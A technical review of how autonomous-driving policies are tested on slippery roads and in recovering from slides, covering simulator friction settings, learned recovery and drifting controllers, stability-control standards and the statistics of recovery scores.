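A car may slide off this curve for one of four reasons. The perception system may not have recognised that the road was wet. The policy may have had that information and still chosen 16 m/s. The policy may have chosen a safe speed, but the tracking controller may have steered or braked so sharply that the tyres went past the point of peak grip. Or the car's stability system may have failed to prevent a spin, although even a working system can't add grip and so wouldn't make 16 m/s possible.

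*GripMap* (2025) describes a clear failure of speed choice in autonomous racing. A car spun while overtaking away from the usual racing line, where the track had less grip. When the spin was reproduced in simulation, the planner stayed within its assumed tyre limits, but the real limits were lower. With a map of the actual grip, the car entered the corner more slowly and moved to a part of the track with better grip.

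A controller that assumes a fixed friction coefficient can fail in the same way. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) tests several controllers on a track that starts dry, followed by sections with coefficients of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4. One controller assumed a coefficient of 0.6, as on a wet road, and crashed after 262 m, in the 0.3 section. With that error, a car would take a curve up to 41% faster than its grip allows.

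Without perception of the road ahead, a car can measure grip only on the surface it is already driving on. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text, to label the road ahead as dry, wet or snowy. A program converts the label into a friction coefficient, which limits how hard a conventional controller may brake and corner. The system completed every trial in CARLA and outperformed a conventional controller without this information. However, it updates the label only every 2 seconds. At 16 m/s, the car travels 32 m in that time, four times the distance it needs to slow down for the curve.

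A test report should therefore state which of these parts the test includes. If the tester gives the policy the true friction coefficient, the result doesn't show whether the policy can recognise a wet road. A simulated car without stability control may spin where a production car would not. If the simulator makes the road look wet but doesn't reduce grip, the test covers only perception.

### Rain and grip in CARLA

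Zhu and colleagues compared ten simulators and found that nine, including CARLA, don't set tyre friction from the weather. A tester who turns on heavy rain in CARLA changes the camera images and has to reduce the grip separately.

In *3CSim*, Čávojský, Šlapak and colleagues (2024) built 32 rare traffic situations in CARLA, with a choice of nine weather conditions, to test how well driving systems control the car. They don't mention changing the friction. If friction stayed the same, passing such a test in the rain would be evidence that a policy can cope with rainy images, but not with longer stopping distances.

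CARLA offers two ways to reduce tyre grip. CARLA's *How to add friction triggers* explains how to place an invisible box on the map, with its size in centimetres and a friction value that applies to the wheels of any vehicle inside it. This suits an icy patch. *Control and monitor vehicle physics* explains how to set each wheel's friction directly while the simulation runs. A tester could use this to make the whole road slippery from the start, take away grip suddenly, or simulate ice under only the left wheels.

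However, the numbers in these settings are not friction coefficients in the usual sense. The default tyre friction in CARLA's source code is 3.5. If that were the coefficient in the formula above, a car could take the 50 m curve at 41 m/s, or nearly 150 km/h. Setting the value to 0.4 may therefore not produce a road with a coefficient of 0.4. The tester can find the effective coefficient by braking as hard as possible on a straight road and measuring the stopping distance:

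μ = v² / (2gd)

A car that stops from 20 m/s in 51 m has an effective friction coefficient of 0.4. On a grippy surface, this calculation may underestimate the coefficient, because the brakes may reach their limit before the tyres do.

### Simulators with more and less tyre physics

Some simulators have no friction limit. *SceneFactory-3D* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which presents a successor to SceneFactory, notes that two widely used simulators, Waymax and GPUDrive, normally move cars by geometric rules without tyre forces. In such a simulator, a car can take the 50 m curve at 16 m/s on any surface.

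SceneFactory simulates the car's body, wheels and suspension, but it only approximates the forces from slip angles and uses the same friction everywhere in a simulated world. SceneFactory-3D calculates the force separately for each wheel, so one lane can be slippery and the next one dry. The sideways force rises in proportion to the slip angle until it reaches the friction limit, then stays constant at larger angles. A wheel carrying 4,000 N reaches the limit at about 4.4 degrees when the surface coefficient is 1, and at 0.8 degrees when it is 0.18.

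Other simulators include that fall in tyre force. The Pacejka model that Ilie and colleagues use has it, and BeamNG's *Physics Materials* describes separate coefficients for gripping and sliding, with a gradual change from one to the other as sliding speed increases. A simple limit is probably enough to test whether a policy slows down before a slippery curve. The fall matters much more when the car is already sliding, because a controller that steers too far then loses force it would keep in SceneFactory-3D.

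Training without tyre physics can cause failures even on dry roads. Zhu and colleagues trained one policy with a simple geometric car model and another with SceneFactory's full car model. The policy trained with the simple model reached its goal in every run with that model, but in only 47.3% of runs with the full model. The policy trained with the full model reached its goal in 80.1% of runs with the full model.

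### Learned policies with less grip

In a second experiment with SceneFactory, Zhu and colleagues compared two policies that learned by trial and error in simulation. One was trained only on dry asphalt. The other was trained in a set of worlds of which 10% were labelled wet, and only this policy received the road type and water depth as inputs. The grip didn't change during a drive. The tests used 64 new road layouts with 624 cars in total. The last column shows the hardest braking a car would have needed at any moment to avoid hitting another, averaged over the cars.

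| Surface and friction coefficient | Policy | Reached goal | Collided | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 1.1 | Informed | 77.2% | 5.1% | 37.1 |
| Dry, 1.1 | Uninformed | 77.9% | 6.3% | 50.2 |
| Wet, 0.86 | Informed | 77.9% | 5.9% | 27.8 |
| Wet, 0.86 | Uninformed | 78.0% | 6.3% | 58.7 |
| Flooded, 0.001 | Informed | 8.2% | 0.6% | 0.93 |
| Flooded, 0.001 | Uninformed | 8.0% | 1.0% | 0.99 |

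The information made no difference to how often the cars reached their goals. Zhu and colleagues interpret the lower braking figure on the wet road as a sign that the informed policy had learned to brake more gently, but I would be cautious about that interpretation.

No car can brake harder than 8.4 m/s² on that surface, so averages of 28 and 59 must come largely from moments when cars almost touched. The required braking is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap, so it becomes very large as the gap approaches zero. The collision rates on the wet road differ by only two or three cars.

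The paper is also inconsistent about whether tyre grip varied during training. In one passage, grip is the same in every world and only the policy's inputs differ, but in another, each world has its own tyre friction. The collapse on the flooded road shows that grip changed in the tests. If it didn't change in training, the informed policy could not have learned what its wet-road input meant.

The choice of surfaces also limits the experiment. Because the simulator caps the coefficient at 1, the wet road lowered the highest cornering speed by only about 7%. Hardly any driving was possible on the flooded road, so its low collision rate probably means that most cars barely moved. Coefficients between 0.3 and 0.6 would have been more informative.

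The SceneFactory-3D experiment uses a better range. Zhu and colleagues simulated a straight two-lane road on which the right lane closes after 150 m and five of 12 cars have to merge. Traffic in the open lane started at 2–8 m/s. They repeated the same 1,024 starting situations under 21 combinations of friction and slope, so any difference came from the road. One group of policies was trained only on normal roads, a second on varied roads, and a third on varied roads with information about the friction and slope ahead. The first two groups got no warning of slippery patches.

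When the coefficient fell from 1 to 0.18, the share of cars that got past the closure dropped by 18%, and a measure of driving risk rose by up to 29%. Every controller did worse with less grip, and a slippery patch in one lane also affected cars in the other. The policies with advance information didn't need to recognise the surface from images, but they still didn't slow down in anticipation, so the failure was in how they chose their speed. Results varied more between training runs of the same kind than between the three kinds of training, so the experiment gives little evidence that practice on varied roads helped.

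At these speeds, the difficulty probably came more from braking and accelerating than from cornering. Following the merging path at 8 m/s takes at most 0.9 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which the tyres can provide even at a friction coefficient of 0.18. Stopping from 8 m/s takes about 17 m at that coefficient, compared with 3 or 4 m at full grip. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) tests learned policies on icy turns instead, because turning is more sensitive to friction than driving straight.

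### Training with randomised friction

Developers can prepare a policy for different surfaces by changing the friction coefficient from one training run to the next. The early policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) took sharp curves at impossible speeds because the simulator had no friction limit. The researchers added one, so a car that enters a turn too fast now runs wide. They drew each car's coefficient at random from between 0.7 and 1.3 and did not give the policy the value.

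On the 50 m curve, these coefficients allow maximum speeds of 18.5 and 25.3 m/s. A policy that must handle the whole range should stay near the lower speed, unless it can work out the grip from how the car responds. But this training would not teach it to slow to 14 m/s, as a coefficient of 0.4 requires. The range covers good and mediocre dry roads, and perhaps mildly wet ones.

*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) compares policies trained with different amounts of random variation in friction. With more variation, lap times tended to rise, but the cars strayed less from the track. The researchers chose the smallest of the three non-zero amounts as a compromise between speed and robustness. Most people would accept a slower drive on public roads to avoid leaving the road, so a developer of self-driving cars might reasonably choose more variation.

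*Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) varies the whole tyre curve by using new random values of B, C and D in the Pacejka formula for each training run. This changes the height of the peak, the slip angle at which it occurs and how the force falls beyond it. It also adds noise to the tyre forces. This noise carries over from one moment to the next, so it acts more like a temporary bias than fresh noise.

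A policy that drives well on slippery tyres may not be able to handle a change of grip. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) reports that a learned racing controller beat its baseline on both grippy and slippery tyres, but the controller was retrained from scratch for the slippery ones. Testing its response to a sudden loss of grip would require fitting slippery tyres to a car whose controller had trained only on grippy ones.

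## Recovering a car that is already sliding

A policy that approaches a slippery bend too fast can still avoid a slide by braking before the bend. Once the rear tyres have started to slide, the policy has to stop the car from spinning before it can steer back to its lane. In some tests, the tester puts the car into a slide, hands it over to the policy and checks whether the policy regains control.

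The policies in these tests receive the car's speed, sideslip angle and yaw rate instead of camera images, and they output steering and speed or pedal commands. Most were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions in a simulator and receives a reward for good results.

### Sideslip, yaw rate and the phase plane

The sideslip angle changes whenever the car's body and its direction of travel turn at different rates:

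rate of change of sideslip = a/v − r

Here a is the sideways acceleration, v is the speed and r is the yaw rate. The direction of travel turns at a rate of a/v, while the body turns at r. Grip limits a, so at 20 m/s and a friction coefficient of 0.4, the direction of travel can turn by at most 11 degrees a second. If the body is rotating at 30 degrees a second, the sideslip angle changes by at least 19 degrees a second until the yaw rate falls, whatever the policy does.

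The yaw rate depends on the balance between the front and rear tyres. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limit*, use a model of the car that, at small steering angles, gives

rate of change of yaw rate = (l₁F₁ − l₂F₂) / I

F₁ and F₂ are the sideways forces at the front and rear axles, l₁ and l₂ are the distances from the axles to the centre of gravity, and I is the car's resistance to rotation. While the tyres grip, a little extra sideslip increases the force at the rear, which pushes the tail back into line. Once the rear tyres reach their limit, extra sideslip adds no force and the tail keeps swinging round, which engineers call oversteer.

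A phase plane is a graph with sideslip on one axis and yaw rate on the other. Each point is a state of the car, and an arrow at each point shows how that state changes if the driver doesn't change the controls. The origin, where the car drives straight ahead, is a stable equilibrium because a car that starts close enough to it returns by itself.

The plane also contains drift equilibria, where the car slides round a bend with a large but constant sideslip angle and a constant yaw rate. Ilie and colleagues explain that each of these is a saddle point. Some small disturbances to the drift die out and others grow, so the driver has to keep correcting. In a rear-wheel-drive car, the driver does this with the throttle and steering. More throttle uses up grip at the rear tyres, which makes the car rotate faster, and steering against the slide reduces the force at the front, which makes it rotate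 more slowly.

From many other states, the arrows lead away from every equilibrium, including the stable one, and the car will spin unless somebody acts. If sideslip and yaw rate have the same sign, the rotation reduces the sideslip and the car is already coming out of the slide, but if they have opposite signs, the rotation makes the slide worse.

Each plane applies to only one speed, because a/v shrinks as the car goes faster. *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* (2026) therefore adds speed as a third axis. Ordinary driving stays inside a stable region of that plot, while a policy trained to drift around a racetrack frequently leaves it.

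### What stability control is built to do

Electronic stability control compares the car's rotation with the rotation the driver is steering for and brakes individual wheels when the two differ. If the tail slides out in a left-hand bend, for example, the system can brake the right front wheel, which turns the car against the spin. It can also cut engine power.

Ilie and colleagues describe stability control systems as built to keep a car inside the stable region, not to bring it back from outside. Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, similarly argue that stability control can't return an oversteering car to normal grip because it doesn't steer. However, neither paper compares its policy with a production stability system.

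The American standard for stability control, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 126, uses a manoeuvre called sine with dwell. On a dry road at 80 km/h, a machine turns the steering wheel one way, then the other, holds it there for half a second and returns it to the centre. One second after the wheel returns to the centre, the yaw rate must be no more than 35% of the peak it reached after the steering changed direction. After 1.75 seconds, it must be no more than 20%. To prevent manufacturers from passing with a car that hardly turns, the standard also requires a car or light truck to have moved at least 1.83 m sideways by 1.07 seconds after the steering began, in the runs with larger steering angles.

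The machine steers in a fixed pattern regardless of how the car responds, so the test measures how well the car resists a spin. It doesn't require the car to return to a lane, which is part of what a learned policy has to do after a slide.

### Seven conditions for recovery

Ilie and colleagues count a car as recovered when seven quantities are within their limits at the same moment.

| Quantity | Limit in either direction |
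|---|---|
| Steering angle | 10° |
| Sideslip angle | 4° |
| Yaw rate | 10° per second |
| Rate of change of sideslip | about 400° per second |
| Rate of change of yaw rate | about 1,000° per second, each second |
| Heading error | 5° |
| Cross-track error | 1.1 m |

The first five conditions require the car to be near the stable point of the phase plane, and the last two require it to be in its lane and facing along it. The lane is 2.2 m wide, and the car must stay within 1.1 m of the centre throughout the recovery. Cross-track error is measured at the car's centre of gravity, so half the car can be outside the lane before the run counts as a failure.

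This definition is stricter than one that looks only at sideslip, and its limits are easy to adapt to another car. But the car needs to meet the conditions only once. Ilie and colleagues rely on the two rate limits to exclude a car that is passing through the region, and these limits are very loose. A car whose sideslip is changing at 100 degrees a second crosses the whole permitted range in 0.08 seconds, yet is well within the limit of 400. An accidental success is less likely because the car must also meet the other conditions during that time. Requiring the car to stay within the limits for several seconds, as Lee and Kong do for sideslip, would be a better safeguard.

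### Learning to race before learning to recover

Ilie and colleagues suspected that a policy would recover from a slide better if it had first learned to race. A racing driver who drifts through a corner has to control the slide and then end it as the car leaves the corner, and a driver who has lost control needs the same skills to recover.

The policy is a small network that takes in the car's forward and sideways speed, sideslip, yaw rate, wheel speed, heading error and cross-track error, and the shape of the track just ahead. It outputs a steering angle and a target speed 100 times a second.

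In the first stage, the policy drove round a simulated track for 120 million steps, or about 333 hours. It received a reward for progress along the track and a penalty for leaving it. Drifting itself was not rewarded, but the policy learned to drift because this was the fastest way through the corners.

In the second stage, the policy trained on recovery for another 50 million steps. Each attempt began in the middle of a straight lane with a random speed, a sideslip angle of up to 20 degrees, a yaw rate of up to 45 degrees a second and a heading error of up to 45 degrees. The policy gained 100 points for recovering, lost 50 for leaving the lane and lost 0.01 for every step. Even the slowest recovery within the time limit lost only about 20 points to the step penalty, so the rewards favoured a slow recovery over a faster attempt that might fail.

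Between the stages, Ilie and colleagues kept the network that chooses actions but reset the one that estimates future reward, because its estimates applied only to racing. They also temporarily made the policy's actions more random so that it would try new ones.

The test used 294 starting states, which combine seven sideslip angles, seven yaw rates, two speeds and three heading errors. Sideslip reaches 80 degrees and yaw rate reaches 745 degrees a second, far beyond the training range. Ilie and colleagues chose these extremes so that no controller could recover from the worst combinations. The percentages are therefore useful only for comparing controllers. Because the values are evenly spaced around zero, in two of the states the car is driving straight down the middle of the lane and already meets all seven conditions.

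Ilie and colleagues compared the learned policies with two conventional controllers. One, Stanley, steers according to heading error and cross-track error and, in this test, keeps the car at its starting speed. The other, a model-predictive controller, plans ahead. Each controller's recovery time in the table is an average over the states from which both it and Stanley recovered.

| Controller | Recovered, of all 294 | Of the 38 Stanley managed | Of the other 256 | Mean time on Stanley's states |
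|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0.79 s |
| Predictive controller | 43 | 34 | 9 | 0.77 s |
| Recovery training only | 94 | 36 | 58 | 0.35 s |
| Recovery training only, wider range of starts | 87 | 36 | 51 | 0.34 s |
| Recovery training only, range widened in stages | 92 | 36 | 56 | 0.87 s |
| Racing only | 95 | 36 | 59 | 0.97 s |
| Racing, then recovery | 109 | 37 | 72 | 0.35 s |

The most surprising result is that the policy trained only on racing did as well as the policy trained only on recovery. It was particularly good at starts where the car's rotation was making the slide worse. Stanley succeeded almost only where the rotation was already bringing the car out of the slide.

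The two policies trained from a wider range of starting states recovered from slightly fewer states than the policy trained from the original range. Developers therefore can't assume that training with larger disturbances will produce a policy that can handle larger disturbances on the road.

The evidence that racing followed by recovery training works better than either one alone is weaker. The combined policy recovered from 15 more states than the recovery-only policy, but it trained for 170 million steps, compared with 120 million in the paper's standard setting. Ilie and colleagues report a single count for each kind of training, so some of the difference may also come from chance. On the harder states, the combined policy took 0.94 seconds on average to recover, compared with 0.51 for the recovery-only policy, but it recovered from 14 more of them. Recovering from those additional states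 may take longer under any policy.

The large gap between the learned policies and the conventional controllers also has more than one possible cause. Ilie and colleagues report a 187% improvement over Stanley, but Stanley couldn't brake or accelerate. *Post-Collision Trajectory Restoration for a Single-track Ackermann Vehicle* (2026) reports that, in simulation, a hand-designed controller reduced both the peak rotation and the sideways deviation when it used drive force as well as steering. Some of Stanley's failures may therefore be due to its fixed speed. The predictive controller could change speed, but its tyre model didn't include the loss of sideways grip caused by braking and accelerating. Ilie and colleagues acknowledge that better predictive controllers exist for drifting and do not claim to beat them.

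### From simulation to a 1:10-scale car

Ilie and colleagues repeated the comparison with Stanley on a real car at one-tenth scale. To make it slide at low speed, they fitted 3D-printed covers over its tyres and drove it on a smooth epoxy floor. They first measured how the car behaved, adjusted the simulator to match and retrained the policy, varying the most important tyre and steering properties slightly from one training attempt to the next.

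Each run replayed a recorded series of steering and speed commands to start a slide, and then the controller took over. The experiment used three such series, with 30 runs planned for each controller on each series. One run produced corrupted data, which left 179 runs. The starting values in the table are medians because the same commands didn't always produce the same slide.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
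|---|---|---|---|
| Sideslip angle | −6° | −19° | 28° |
| Yaw rate | 45° per second | 92° per second | −120° per second |
| Speed | 3.9 m/s | 3.5 m/s | 3.2 m/s |
| Heading error | −16° | 0° | −36° |
| Learned policy recovered | 30 of 30 (100%) | 28 of 29 (96.6%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Stanley recovered | 21 of 30 (70%) | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 0 of 30 |

In all three, sideslip and yaw rate have opposite signs, so the rotation was making the slide worse. The learned policy's advantage is much too large to be due to chance, but with 30 runs, its true success rate from the hard state could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%.

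These runs are good evidence that the policy's skill extends beyond the simulator, but weaker evidence that it extends to full-size cars. At one-tenth scale, a lane 2.2 m wide corresponds to a road 22 m wide, and the car could stray the equivalent of 11 m from the centre. If the grip is the same, speeds and times grow with the square root of length. The hard state then corresponds roughly to a full-size car travelling at 10 m/s and rotating at 38 degrees a second, and the median recovery time of 1.19 seconds to about 3.8 seconds.

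The car braked to a stop as soon as it met the seven conditions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy could have kept it under control afterwards. The path was straight and had no traffic. The policy had been trained for this floor, so the experiment didn't test it on an unexpected surface.

### Slides from a kick plate or a collision

A car may start to slide when there is an obstacle ahead. Lee and Kong tested this case by simulating a kick plate, a moving panel in the road that driver-training centres use to jerk a car's rear wheels sideways as it drives over.

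In the simulation, a BMW saloon crosses the plate at about 70 km/h on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.4. For 0.3 seconds, the simulator applies a turning moment of 8,000 to 10,000 newton-metres in a random direction. Acting alone, this would leave the car rotating at about 46 to 58 degrees a second. The policy takes over when the push ends. One or two of the three lanes may have an obstacle 30 to 70 m ahead. Even without sliding, the car needs about 48 m to stop on that surface, so braking alone can't avoid the nearer obstacles.

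The policy receives eight values that describe the car's motion and position, and 90 distances to the nearest obstacle or road edge, one for each degree of a 90-degree arc in front of the car. It outputs a pedal position and the speed at which to turn the steering wheel, up to 700 degrees a second. An earlier version chose the steering angle directly and learned to swing the wheel from one extreme to the other in a single 0.05-second step, which no real steering system could do, so Lee and Kong introduced the speed limit.

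Researchers collected 21 minutes of demonstrations from a person using a gaming wheel, who succeeded in only about 15% of attempts when the push and the obstacles were unknown in advance. They then trained five policies and tested each in 500 runs.

| Training | Succeeded |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.4% |
| Imitation through a reward for human-like driving, with reinforcement learning | 8.6% |
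| Reinforcement learning alone | 19.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with ordinary imitation | 34.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with selective imitation | 81.8% |

Behaviour cloning succeeded in two of the 500 runs, far less often than the person it copied. When the demonstrations are poor and every mistake in handling the car has serious consequences, plain imitation seems nearly useless for this task. The most successful policy copied the human only when it estimated that the human's action would lead to a better result than its own. It also added its own successful runs to the demonstrations as it improved.

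Lee and Kong consider 87 of the controller's 91 failures unavoidable because obstacles blocked the sliding car's path. Excluding those failures would raise the success rate from 81.8% to 99%. However, the paper gives no calculation to show that no other controller could have avoided the obstacles, so 81.8% is the safer figure.

The policy also worked with a real steering wheel and motor connected to the simulator, succeeding in 78.2% of 500 runs. Success fell much further, to 37% over 100 runs, when Lee and Kong lowered the friction coefficient by 20%, to 0.32. They say the tyres often couldn't produce enough force even with full steering against the slide. If so, the drop was due more to the slippery road than to the policy. Raising the coefficient by 20% made no difference, with success at 82%.

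Lee and Kong also gave two conventional controllers the paths from 100 runs in which the policy had succeeded. One followed the path in 71 runs and the other in 47. As in Ilie and colleagues' comparison, the conventional controllers were at a disadvantage. They couldn't use the pedals, and the test included only situations the learned policy had already solved.

In *Self-learning Drift Control of Automated Vehicles Beyond Handling Limit After Rear-end Collision*, Yin and colleagues (2020) tested a policy that, according to Ilie and colleagues, had to stop a simulated car from spinning after another car hit it from behind at high speed. The policy did better than no stabilisation, but Yin and colleagues didn't compare it with any other controller.

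The three studies, like the test for stability control, use different rules for success.

| Test | Cause of the slide | The car passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Sine with dwell | A fixed steering pattern | Its yaw rate falls quickly enough after the steering ends, and it has moved far enough sideways |
| Yin and colleagues | A rear-end collision | It comes to a stop |
| Lee and Kong | A kick plate | Its sideslip angle stays below 1° for 5 seconds, without a spin, a collision or leaving the road |
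| Ilie and colleagues | A chosen starting state | It meets all seven conditions once, without leaving its lane |

The same run could pass one test and fail another. A car that slides into the next lane, straightens up and drives on passes Lee and Kong's test but fails Ilie and colleagues' test. Passing this car makes sense because its own lane may be blocked. A car that stops sideways across its lane meets Yin and colleagues' condition, although the next driver may hit it. A car that returns to the middle of its lane and then slides again half a second later passes only Ilie and colleagues' test. The three papers' success rates therefore can't be compared.

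### Learned drifting on full-size cars

Learned drifting policies have driven full-size cars, which none of the recovery policies above has done. *Reference-Free Formula Drift with Reinforcement Learning* (Djeumou, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) trained policies for a Toyota Supra and a Lexus LC 500. The Supra had a stronger engine, and its steering and suspension were made for drifting. The Lexus was modified only for computer control, and its slower response made it easier to spin.

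The researchers built a simulator for each car from recorded driving. The Supra's recordings consisted of 17 drifting attempts of 10 to 60 seconds each, or at most 17 minutes of data. The policy then practised in the simulator. It received a reward for the energy the rear tyres lost through sliding, which encouraged large drift angles, and further rewards for driving smoothly and passing close to chosen points on the track.

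The policies drove the real cars without further training. The Supra reached a sideslip angle of 63 degrees and the Lexus 45 degrees. On a circular track, the Supra missed its target point by 17 cm on average and the Lexus by 10 cm. On the figure-eight and slalom courses, the average errors were between 24 and 39 cm. In all the runs that Djeumou and colleagues show, the cars stayed within the edges of the track, which was up to 14 m wide.

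This is strong evidence that a learned policy can control a full-size car far outside its stable region. The figure-eight and slalom are especially relevant because the car has to end a slide in one direction before it begins one in the other. But the policy started each slide itself, on a track it had trained for, and was not tested on slides caused by an outside disturbance. Its reward also encouraged it to keep sliding, whereas recovery requires ending the slide.

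He et al. came closer to a disturbance test, although only in a simulation of a 1:10-scale car, and success still meant holding the drift. They trained drifting policies on one fixed model of the car, then tested them with different starting states, different car properties and noise added to the car's motion. The policies trained with reinforcement learning kept high success rates. They generally did better than both a policy trained by imitation alone and the conventional controller that had supplied its demonstrations.

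Variation in tyres and roads is another problem, as the drop in Lee and Kong's results shows. In *One Model to Drift Them All*, Djeumou, Lew and colleagues (2025) addressed this with a network that estimates how the car is behaving from current measurements. A predictive controller then uses this estimate to choose the steering and throttle. A single network worked for both the Supra and the Lexus, with different tyres and in varying road conditions. It matched task-specific networks and outperformed them in unfamiliar conditions. A controller of this kind would be a much harder baseline for a learned recovery policy to beat than Stanley.

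### Where the policies get their information

All these policies need to know the sideslip angle, which is hard to measure on an ordinary car. Ilie and colleagues used an external motion-capture system that located their small car 200 times a second. Lee and Kong took the exact value from the simulator, along with the distances to obstacles. The Supra and the Lexus estimated it from on-board GPS and motion sensors, so the drifting results don't depend on equipment outside the car.

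A policy that drives from cameras would face an additional difficulty, because a front camera may not show the road the car is sliding towards. A camera with a 60-degree field of view covers 30 degrees to either side of where the car points, so at 45 degrees of sideslip that road is outside the picture.

In Ilie and colleagues' design, the recovery controller takes over from the driving policy after a loss of control and hands the car back once it meets the seven conditions. A developer could combine such a controller with any of the camera or map-view policies in the earlier sections, but would then also have to test both handovers. These tests would check whether the car detects a slide early enough to activate the recovery controller, and whether the driving policy can continue from the car's position and heading when it regains control.

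## What a recovery score can and cannot show

Most of the tests described so far report a single score, such as 20 recoveries in 20 runs or 109 in 294. The score is evidence that a policy can recover on the road only if the success rule counts the right runs as recoveries, the tester made enough runs from suitable starting states, and the policy itself caused the failures. Even then, the result may not apply to other kinds of driving.

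### What counts as a recovery

Recovery scores under the protocol Kieto proposes depend on its exact limits. Its six offsets (up to 3 m) and five headings (up to 30 degrees) give 30 starting positions. The car has 5 seconds to come within 0.5 m and 5 degrees of its lane, and it must stay there for 1 second.

Kieto doesn't state whether that 1 second must end within the 5 seconds. Suppose a policy steers back gradually, halving the remaining offset every 1.75 seconds.

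| Starting offset | Within 0.5 m after | Within 0.25 m after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.75 s | 3.5 s |
| 2 m | 3.5 s | 5.25 s |
| 3 m | 4.5 s | 6.3 s |

If the 1-second holding period may end after the time limit, this policy recovers from all three offsets. If it must end within the limit, the policy fails from 3 m, because it needs 5.5 seconds. With a tolerance of 0.25 m, the policy recovers only from 1 m. The recovery rate for the same driving is therefore 100%, 67% or 33%. A 3-second holding period would exclude cars that are only crossing the lane, but the policy would then recover only from 1 m unless the tester extended the time limit.

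The protocol also fixes the car's position and heading but not its speed. At 8 m/s, about the speed of Kieto's training drives, a car pointing 30 degrees outward moves sideways at 4 m/s. Even if it turns back with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², it travels another 2.1 m outward before it is parallel to the lane. If it starts 3 m from the lane's centre, it ends up 5.1 m away. On a two-lane street, that puts it on the far side of the oncoming lane or on the pavement. The car can still pass the test, because the rule excludes only collisions. A car that starts from rest avoids most of this outward movement.

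The car points away from its lane's centre in 12 of the 30 positions and back towards the centre in another 12, so a single average would mix hard cases with easy ones. Kieto plans to report the recovery rate and time for each combination of offset and heading, which avoids this problem.

The recovery score also depends on the lane points supplied to the policy. The policy receives the lane ahead as a row of points, starting from the lane point nearest the car. On a street with 3.5 m lanes, a car displaced by 3 m towards the middle is only 0.5 m from the centre of the oncoming lane. The program would then probably supply points from the wrong lane, and the policy could fail by following them correctly. When the points are right, they give the lane's exact location, based on the simulator's map and the car's true position. A high recovery rate might therefore show only that the policy can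 steer towards a path it has been given. Kieto acknowledges that the policy may rely heavily on these points and suggests testing it without them.

Kieto saw the policy leave the lane, or even the road, and then return, but gives no count of how often it tried and failed. The training drives started with offsets of at most 0.25 m sideways and 3 degrees in heading, so the protocol would test up to 12 times the sideways offset and 10 times the heading offset. Kieto also proposes running the protocol on policies trained with no displaced starts, with the current small ones, and with dedicated recovery drives. Comparing the results would show how far practice with small displacements helps with larger ones.

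### Exact intervals for small numbers of runs

A policy that recovers in all 20 runs may still fail fairly often. An exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval gives the range of true recovery rates reasonably compatible with a result. If the true recovery rate is p, the probability of 20 failures in 20 runs is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 2.5% when p is 16.8%, the upper end of the interval for 0 recoveries in 20 runs. By symmetry, the interval for 20 recoveries in 20 runs includes failure rates up to 16.8%.

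| Result | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0–17% |
| 10 of 20 | 27–73% |
| 20 of 20 | 83–100% |
| 72 of 72 | 95–100% |
| 368 of 368 | 99–100% |

The common textbook formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), doesn't work for such results. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that the formula's interval has zero width when every run succeeds or every run fails, so 20 of 20 would appear to prove a rate of exactly 100%. That paper recommends the Wilson interval, which gives 84–100% for 20 of 20. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) prefers the exact interval because Wilson's can miss the true rate more often than it should when that rate is near 0 or 100%, though the choice makes little difference with 20 runs.

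How the tester chose the runs matters much more. Exact intervals require independent runs from the same distribution, as *CORE-RL* (2026) explains. *CORE-RL* uses these intervals to certify learned control policies, and meets the requirement by drawing every starting state and disturbance at random.

The 20 ChauffeurNet runs were hand-picked variations on one bend, not a random sample. Two of the models recovered only in the slower half. If the researchers had chosen 15 slow starts and 5 fast ones, the same models might have recovered in 75% of runs, which is outside the confidence interval for 10 of 20. The interval accounts for chance in random sampling, but not for the choice of speeds. Repeating the same 20 runs in a deterministic simulator would add no information.

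A random draw also has to include the place. Suppose a tester runs Kieto's 30 starting positions at ten places, making 300 runs. Runs at the same place tend to have the same outcome, since the bend, the markings and the kerb are the same. If outcomes at one place have a correlation of ρ, then n runs with m at each place are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With a correlation of 0.3, the 300 runs are worth about 31. More places would help far more than more runs at the same ones.

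All these intervals describe one trained network. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Drive*, tested planners after further training on nuPlan recordings. When they repeated the training with a different random seed, the two resulting networks had different pass/fail results on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. To credit a training method with better recovery, a developer therefore needs to train several networks with each method and run each network many times.

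The same work shows how a small test can mislead. On 56 scenarios, two updated versions of Diffusion Planner scored 0.828 and 0.832 in closed loop, slightly better than the original's 0.823. On 630 scenarios, they scored 0.820 and 0.829, below the original's 0.851.

### The grid and the baseline

The recovery rate also depends on the chosen range of starting states. Ilie and colleagues widened the sideslip and yaw-rate ranges of their 294-state grid until no controller recovered from the corners, and their best policy recovered from 109 states, or 37%. If they had extended both ranges by one more step in each direction, using nine values each of sideslip and yaw rate instead of seven, the grid would have had 486 states. The same policy's rate would then have been 22%, assuming no controller recovered from the added states.

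The policy was trained at speeds from 2 to 12 m/s and with heading errors of up to 45 degrees, but the test grid covered only speeds of 4 and 5 m/s and heading errors of up to 10 degrees. The 37% therefore does not measure recovery from slides at 12 m/s, although training included them.

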